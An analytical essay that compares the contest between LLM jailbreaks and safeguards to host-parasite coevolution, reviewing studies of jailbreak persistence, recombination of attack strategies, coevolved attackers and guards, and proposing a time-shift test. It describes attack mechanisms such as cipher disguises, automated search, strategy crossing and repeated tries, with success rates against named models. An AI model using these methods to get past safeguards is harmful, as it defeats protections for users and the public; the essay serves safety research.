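A nested table is weak evidence of an arms race by itself, and weaker still if it covers only a few closely related types. *The interplay between ecological networks drives host-plasmid community dynamics* states that bacteria and viruses evolve nested tables in arms races but not under fluctuating selection, and Dennehy cites an analysis of 37 experimental studies that found nesting in phages and bacteria. But *Coevolutionary diversification creates nested-modular structure in phage-bacteria interaction networks* describes a model that produces groups with nesting inside each one, even though rare types have an advantage, as in fluctuating selection. *Rapid bacteria-phage coevolution drives the emergence of multi-scale networks* reports that *Escherichia coli* and a phage developed a table with both groups and nesting after only 21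 days in the laboratory.

The protist study, *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, used a table more precisely, to test whether the ranking of strains changed with their opponent. The researchers grew nine strains of a toxic alga with ten strains of a single-celled parasite, using four flasks for each of the 90 combinations. The parasite infected all four flasks in 70 combinations, one to three flasks in 15 and none in 5. If one alga does better than another against every parasite, and only the size of its lead varies, selection will favour the same alga each time and an arms race can follow. If the better alga depends on the parasite, fluctuation becomes possible.

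Changes in rank accounted for 79% of the interaction between strains when measured by the algae's growth, and 76% when measured by the parasites'. The researchers conclude that the potential for fluctuation is high, but they didn't observe fluctuation. Their strains also came from different years and a wide area of the Mediterranean, so many may never have met in the sea.

### The age and diversity of variants

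The Rpm1 study looked for the many DNA differences that build up between variants that coexist for a long time. When a variant has just swept through a population, the DNA around it varies little, because every copy descends from one recent ancestor.

Tellier and colleagues tested how often these signs would appear by simulating DNA sequences for the hosts and parasites in their two gene-for-gene models. They often found the marks of repeated sweeps. The expected mark of trench warfare, an unusual number of variants at middling frequencies, appeared only in the parasites, only in populations of more than 1,000, and only after selection had lasted at least four times as many generations as there were individuals (40,000 generations for a population of 10,000). Sweeps became visible after a quarter of that time. The abstract of the 2014 journal version also limits the trench-warfare finding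 to parasites and "a limited parameter space".

The hosts lacked the mark even when both versions of the gene persisted. Resistance is usually rare in this model, so chance often eliminates its older lineages, and new mutations from the common susceptible version replace them. The two versions then have too little time to diverge. Rpm1 may be an exception because a plant that has lost the whole gene can hardly regain it, which keeps the two lineages separate, whereas the model lets each version mutate into the other equally easily.

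Genetic surveys will therefore detect arms races more easily than trench warfare, even if trench warfare is common. Finding no mark of selection is weak evidence against either pattern, because in the small simulated populations with realistic fitness costs, the sequences looked as if no selection had taken place.

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the neutral mutations that build up around a gene at a fairly steady rate. The closest substitute is the date when someone first recorded a technique that people still use. That date gives the technique's minimum age, but it can't show that people have used it continuously since.

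### Why a return does not prove trench warfare

In a model with only two variants per side, such as Märkle and Tellier's, an arms race also brings old variants back, because mutation can restore one that has vanished. A time-shift test of such a population could give a table much like the second one above, even though each variant disappeared completely before it returned.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether the variant was absent or only rare in the meantime, and they can't tell from a small sample. If 20 parasites from one date all lack a variant, its true share could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

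Tellier and colleagues doubt time-shift tests more broadly. They think researchers should probably use these tests to distinguish the two patterns only in large populations where resistance and infectivity reduce fitness by an intermediate to large amount, because trench warfare rarely occurred elsewhere in their simulations. But they didn't simulate a time-shift test, and their models have only two variants per side, so the models can't show open-ended escalation, which such a test detects best. Their warning applies mainly to anyone who treats fluctuating success as proof that variants persist.

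### An equivalent test for AI models

A time-shift test for jailbreaks would need old versions of a model, old jailbreaks and a way to compare them fairly. The design below adapts the biological tests and is not a published protocol.

The defenders would be dated copies of one company's system. Each copy has to include the model and the classifiers and instructions in use at the time. The test should use only requests that the company's rules forbade at every date. Otherwise a change in the rules would look like a change in the strength of the defenses.

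The researchers would draw perhaps 20 jailbreaks from those in use at each date to serve as the attackers. Choosing only jailbreaks that still work on a particular version would repeat the bias in how Lopez Pascua and colleagues collected their phages. With four dates, 20 jailbreaks per date and 25 forbidden requests, testing every jailbreak with every request on every version takes 8,000 answers. Each cell of the table would contain 500 answers but from only 20 jailbreaks. If each jailbreak works on either nearly every request or almost none, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A difference as small as the one in the *Daphnia* study would be undetectable in a single cell, so the researchers would have to average over all cells with the same time gap or collect more jailbreaks.

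One grader should mark all the answers by the same written standard, without knowing the dates. Newer models know more, so they may give more detailed answers than older ones because of greater ability, not weaker safeguards. The grader can correct for this by comparing each answer with the same model's answer when its safeguards are off.

Differences in ability between models cause a second problem. A complicated jailbreak from October might fail on the older January model because that model can't follow the instructions, and the result would look like fluctuation or a chase. Researchers can check for this by using the same jailbreak format with harmless requests. If the older model can't handle those either, they should leave that pairing out.

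#### Frozen attacks and attackers who adapt

The first round of the test would use each jailbreak exactly as originally written. This would show whether old wordings still work, but not whether the mechanisms behind them do. A second round should therefore let attackers adapt the jailbreaks, with the same number of attempts or computing budget for each version.

Human testers can't forget what they have learned since January, so they would be poor substitutes for attackers from that month. An automated attacker could use a library limited to techniques known by a given date. The test should use the same attacking model with every library, and that model's training should end before the earliest date, or it may already know the later techniques. A further round could use attacking models from each date to measure improvements in attackers' tools as well as their ideas.

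| New attacks on old versions | Old attacks on new versions | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly succeed | Mostly fail, even after adapting | Escalation |
| Mostly fail | Mostly fail, even after adapting | A chase |
| Success rises and falls with the gap | Fail for a time, then work again, and people never stopped using them | Trench warfare |
| Success rises and falls with the gap | Fail for a time, then work again after disappearing from use | An arms race in which old variants recur |
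| Mostly succeed | Fail as written, but work once reworded | New wordings, with a mechanism that persists |

The two rows for returning attacks differ only in what happened between the tests, so telling them apart requires samples of real traffic from the whole period. Showing that escalation is an arms race, in the sense of repeated fixation, also requires traffic records, because weaker jailbreaks may remain in use after stronger ones appear.

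#### What retired models rule out

When a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer run it. They can still test January's jailbreaks on October's model, but not the reverse. That test shows whether old attacks work again, but if the attacks keep failing, it can't distinguish escalation from a chase. Success rates published while the old model was available don't help, because they don't cover jailbreaks invented later.

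The company could run the whole test if it had stored each model with its classifiers and settings, though account monitoring would be hard to recreate because it depends on how real users behaved over weeks. Anyone can easily archive an open-weight model, but a downloaded copy lacks the classifiers and monitoring that protect a hosted one.

Biologists who can't store their organisms sometimes compare places instead of dates. Gandon and colleagues explain that if separate populations cycle out of step, differences between places resemble differences over time. Researchers could test jailbreaks fitted to one company's current model on other companies' current models. But the link between place and time is less clear in an arms race, and companies' models differ in many ways besides their position in a cycle. Even for *Daphnia* and its parasite, an experiment on distant ponds found no sign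 that parasites did better against local hosts.

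## Do jailbreaks escalate, replace one another or return?

The exact wordings of jailbreaks change, but some of the mechanisms behind them have lasted for years. Attacks and safeguards have both grown stronger in laboratory contests, and probably also in the most heavily defended categories of misuse. Nobody seems to have documented a jailbreak that stopped working after a patch and later worked again. The published evidence doesn't establish that old variants disappear, as an arms race requires, or that they recover after a decline, as trench warfare requires.

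### Do old jailbreaks still work?

In 2023, people shared jailbreaks openly on websites and forums, and those posts are the best record of which ones stayed in circulation. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) drew on JailbreakChat, a site where users voted on one another's prompts, and JailbreakHub, a set that Xinyue Shen and colleagues had gathered from Reddit, Discord and similar places. Piet's team combined 3,900 jailbreaks dated from February to December 2023 with 19,650 ordinary requests and trained a detector on the first month of data. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

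This suggests that jailbreaks changed slowly, but the sampling may make the change look slower than it was. About 3,000 of the 3,900 examples combine just 76 JailbreakChat prompts with different harmful requests. The site recorded votes, not use, so Piet and colleagues simulated users. About half chose prompts in proportion to their total votes, and the rest in proportion to how fast the votes were rising. A prompt that had collected many votes early in the year therefore kept appearing in the sample, whether or not a developer had since patched it.

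Running old jailbreaks on newer models gives better evidence. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published methods on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within the same family. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks, and suggests that newer models may be less susceptible to methods several years old. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), four comparison attacks failed on all 50 harmful requests put to GPT-5.6 Sol, but with so few requests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

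Other methods have lasted better. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods, including its own, allowing each up to 60 tries at every request in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. For three of the methods, the table gives the share of requests for which at least one try succeeded.

| Model | Search method from 2023 | Strategy-learning method from 2025 | Qi and colleagues' method, 2026 |
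|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.7% | 75.2% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5% | 48.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.7% | 65.5% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 11.2% | 78.2% |

The 2023 method still worked on about half of the requests to DeepSeek's model, but almost never on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method is an automated search that uses the target's replies to write new prompts, so the procedure has lasted even though the prompts it produced in 2023 might well fail on all four models.

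Many of these successes were also of little use to an attacker. Qi and colleagues scored how specific and convincing the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1, counting refusals as 0. The 2023 method averaged 0.11 over all requests on GPT-5.5. Its successful attempts averaged about 0.3 if every failed attempt scored 0, and less otherwise.

Some filters still let many of the 2023 prompts through. Qi and colleagues tested seven filters, including their own, on JailbreakHub, and the filters caught between 31% and 95% of the prompts. The lowest rates may partly reflect the data, because a filter can let some of these prompts through without missing a universal jailbreak. Piet and colleagues kept only about 900 of the 2,674 prompts as universal jailbreaks and discarded more than 1,000 role-play stories that served a single purpose.

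### Have patched jailbreaks come back?

No published study seems to have followed a patched jailbreak through later updates and found it working again. The closest evidence comes from a fixed set of biology jailbreaks that OpenAI ran on successive models without their surrounding safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused a smaller share of them than GPT-5.5 had, so GPT-5.5 must have refused some prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol did not. But OpenAI had not necessarily patched those prompts, and it had strengthened the classifiers around the newer model, so the prompts may not have worked on the service that people used.

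The lack of documented returns is only weak evidence that old jailbreaks don't start working again. Researchers have little reason to retest an attack that everyone believes no longer works, and a developer that finds one working again can fix it without telling anyone.

*For Research Purpose Only* reports that its attack remained partly effective on GPT-5.6 Sol, after the researchers had disclosed it and OpenAI had released newer models. It was much less effective than on the models originally tested in May 2026. This is evidence that the attack survived rather than returned, because it never seems to have stopped working.

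People can easily bring back an old jailbreak if they want to. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns research papers about jailbreaks into working code. Across 30 attacks, the success rates of the system's versions were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, although large differences in both directions could cancel out in that average. Unlike an allele lost from a population, a published jailbreak remains available to anyone who looks it up, even after people have completely stopped using it.

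### Are new jailbreaks really new?

A jailbreak that replaces an older one may be a new combination of elements that attackers have used for years. The 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested on Claude models fit this description fairly well. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen disguise text with a cipher, and while some of the 28 use a single mechanism, others combine several. However, the team chose the set for variety, so it doesn't show how often attackers use each kind.

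Recombining jailbreak strategies can greatly increase the number of possible attacks. An attacking program built by Qi and colleagues began with 50 strategies and expanded them to 200 by collecting ideas from public sources, altering them and crossing them with one another. It kept only new strategies that did not closely resemble existing ones and that worked at least 80% of the time on a small test model. During an attack, it could apply up to three strategies in succession, which gives about eight million possible sequences.

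The researchers then removed parts of the program to see what each contributed. The full version succeeded on 78.2% of HarmBench requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 52.0% without new ideas from outside and 56.5% without altering and combining strategies. Both sources of novelty mattered by similar amounts. A simpler program that picked at random from 200 collected strategies succeeded only 25.2% of the time, so having more strategies was not enough.

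Some new jailbreaks differ sharply from earlier ones. Piet and colleagues kept their detector accurate by retraining it every week on its own labels, which works only if jailbreaks change gradually. But the detector did less well on some machine-generated attacks that looked nothing like the prompts people had written in 2023. A second system, which tested whether a suspicious prompt could get a model to comply with other harmful requests, was better at finding these attacks. The main dataset deliberately left out such machine-generated attacks, so it could not have shown them replacing the older kind.

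Nobody has published the usage figures needed to check whether new jailbreaks become more common than old ones. Piet and colleagues graph five prompts overtaking one another during 2023, but the data come from the simulated users. They also added each prompt to the data only from the day it received the most votes, which could make the shift from one prompt to the next look more sudden than it was.

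### Are both sides getting stronger?

Outside the laboratory, the clearest signs of escalation come from heavily defended categories of misuse. The time the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from minutes to hours between two systems. FAR.AI's testers found that Grok 4.5 resisted universal jailbreaks better than its predecessor in biology, but not in other areas. These comparisons cover few systems, and no one has published a long series of results from the same test in one category.

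The reruns are broadly consistent with escalation. In *JailMeter*, newer models resisted published methods better. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, newer methods worked better against current models. The four methods not in the table above scored between the 2023 method and the team's own, roughly in order of publication.

Both results have other possible explanations. Qi's team designed the most successful method and ran the others on their default settings, which may not suit 2026 models. In *JailMeter*, attacks failed on some small models only because the models couldn't follow the complicated instructions, so a low success rate doesn't always mean a strong safeguard.

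#### Training attackers and guards together

Experiments in which both sides adapt can separate attackers' progress from defenders'. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, mainly studied how to find flaws hidden in code, but also applied their method to jailbreaks. They trained four attacking models and four guards, which are models that decide whether to block a request. The attackers rewrote harmful requests and were rewarded when these got past the guards and drew a harmful answer from a separate model. The guards were rewarded for blocking such requests and for letting harmless ones through. The two sides trained in turns, and a new version regularly replaced the weakest model on each side.

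The researchers first tested the best guard on 1,725 fixed prompts. The share that got a harmful answer fell from 36.0% without a guard to 4.6% with it. A guard trained on fixed examples reduced the share to 9.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on coevolution. Coevolution then halved the remaining share. About half of the prompts were harmless, and about 9% of the harmful ones still succeeded against the best guard.

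Pahwa and colleagues then let attackers from different stages of training write their own prompts and tested those prompts on guards from different stages. This amounts to a small time-shift test, although they report only some of the combinations.

| | Attackers at 25% of training | Attackers at 50% | Final attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at 25% of training | Not reported | Not reported | 38.2% |
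| Guard at 50% | Not reported | Not reported | 31.5% |
| Final guard | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.3% |

The final attackers did well against early guards, and early attackers did badly against the final guard, as expected under escalation. The final guard had kept its resistance to older attacks while learning to stop newer ones. But the experiment had only three stages, and a cycle longer than that would look the same as escalation.

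The code-security experiment shows that both sides can improve while the attackers' success rate stays steady. Attackers' success at hiding a flaw from the first version of the reviewing model rose from 19% to 37%, and reviewers' accuracy against the first attackers rose from 62% to 89%. Attackers facing reviewers from the same stage succeeded about 14% of the time throughout 1,000 rounds, with no clear trend.

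Qi and colleagues trained a guard against their attacking program and saved both at seven stages. They ran every saved attacker against every saved guard. The attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage, while later guards resisted earlier attackers better. The guard also improved against kinds of attack kept out of training, letting through 54% of them at the 50-strategy stage and 26% at the end.

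This too looks like escalation, but the experiment's design favours that result. The attacking program stores every working strategy that isn't redundant, and each guard starts from the previous one. Because the experiment preserves old strategies, it can't show whether attackers would otherwise abandon them.

Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of a deployed model. Pahwa's guards had about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and protected a model with nine billion. The attackers also learned from the guards' confidence scores, whereas an ordinary user usually sees only whether a request has succeeded. Both experiments show that escalation is possible when each side keeps training against the other, but not that companies and attackers behave this way in practice.

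#### The effect of remembering old opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler contest than the one between jailbreaks and patches: the game Core War, in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. In each round, a language model repeatedly modified programs to find one that could beat the winners of earlier rounds. The researchers varied how many past winners the new program had to face, and ran the contest from 96 starting programs.

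The new programs became more general over the rounds, beating or tying with a growing share of 317 human-written programs that they had not trained against. This happened even when each program faced only the previous winner. But when programs faced up to ten past winners, there were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

This suggests that a developer who tests each release against an archive of old jailbreaks is less likely to reopen old gaps. The comparison is loose, because both sides in Core War are the same kind of program, while a jailbreak and a safeguard do different things. The older programs also never changed after their own round, so they couldn't adapt to the newer ones.

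The separate runs also produced programs that behaved more and more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. If jailbreaks develop in the same way, independent attackers could arrive at the same mechanism through very different wordings.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a safeguard

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that writes a new rule whenever it detects a successful jailbreak. The rule describes how the attack disguises a request rather than the request's topic, so it can also stop other requests disguised the same way. Hu and Hooi tested the defence against four attack methods on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in batches of 20 prompts. After the first batch, the success rates of all four fell to nearly zero.

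This shows that a system can patch a known mechanism very quickly if it recognises the first successful attack. It is much weaker evidence about the next mechanism, because the four attack methods did not change in response to the rules. One of them had succeeded only 5.1% of the time without a defence, or about once per batch, so the defence could not lower its success rate by much. Hu and Hooi also report that their defence held up against an attack that combined several disguises to avoid triggering the rules. That is a harder test, but it doesn't show what attackers would do if they could study the defence for months.

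A guard trained against attackers that never change is also weaker than it looks. In the jailbreak experiment by Pahwa and colleagues, such a guard let through 18.6% of the final attackers' prompts, twice as many as a guard whose opponents had kept learning. Kumar and colleagues found a similar result in Core War, where they evolved programs against one human-written opponent each. Together, these programs could beat or tie with 96.3% of 294 human-written opponents, but a single program did so against only 27.9% on average.

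The size of the difference depends on which prompts are counted. Pahwa and colleagues also tested their attackers on WildGuard, an existing guard that played no part in the training. The attackers succeeded 12.4% of the time before coevolution and 27.8% after it. The researchers describe 27.8% as 3.1 times the 8.9% that fixed prompts achieved against the same guard. But about half of the fixed prompts were harmless, and leaving those out would raise 8.9% to roughly 18%. The trained attackers were therefore about 1.6 times as successful as the harmful fixed prompts.

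The number of tries also matters. Qi and colleagues attacked four released models that other researchers had trained by coevolution, and succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests. Success rates in *Peer Pressure* were low, but each fixed prompt got one try, while Qi's program had up to 60 per request. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past a guard, one attempt per request succeeds 5% of the time, but at least one of 60 succeeds about 95% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and this calculation is not a published result, but it shows that the same guard could produce both low and high success rates.

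Testing with only an outdated attack can be just as misleading. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 2023 search method had a success rate of 1.5%, while the newest method reached 78.2% on the same requests with the same number of tries.

### Four ways to read the evidence

An arms race would explain why newer attacks do better and why old ones often fail on newer models. But if an arms race means repeated fixation, old attacks must also disappear from use, and nobody has shown that they do. Attackers can keep everything that has worked, as Qi's program did. The closest biological pattern may be the leapfrog dynamics seen in some phages, where stronger variants become dominant while earlier ones survive.

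Trench warfare would explain why the same mechanisms keep reappearing in new wordings. But it also requires old variants to decline when defences against them are common and recover when those defences become rare. A method that has worked on weakly defended models since 2023 may never have declined, and may have survived only because some developers have not stopped it.

The pattern may also differ between categories of misuse or between layers of safeguards. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly every jailbreak technique tested could be detected by at least one safety filter. Earlier studies had usually tested models without such filters. A jailbreak may therefore keep working against a model's refusal training but fail against the complete service, unless the service's filter misses it. Different filters may have caught different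 techniques.

This third reading fits the uneven results for Grok and for OpenAI's biology prompts, but the categories are not fully separate. A universal jailbreak developed for one purpose may work for another, and a patch for biology may also block it in other categories. This would resemble migration between fields, which can change the pattern in both.

Finally, the contest may be largely one-sided. In that case neither "arms race" nor "trench warfare" fits, because both describe coevolution, in which each side changes in response to the other. If a developer leaves a category poorly defended, attackers can keep using what works and have little reason to invent new attacks. FAR.AI's $58 estimate for finding a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 suggests that some attackers face little pressure to change. A developer can also keep improving its results against published attacks that few people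 still use.

Piet and colleagues argue that attackers changed their jailbreaks in 2023 because developers had trained models to resist the existing ones. But the study's data include no patch dates, and the same changes in votes could have come from users losing interest in old prompts and trying new ones.
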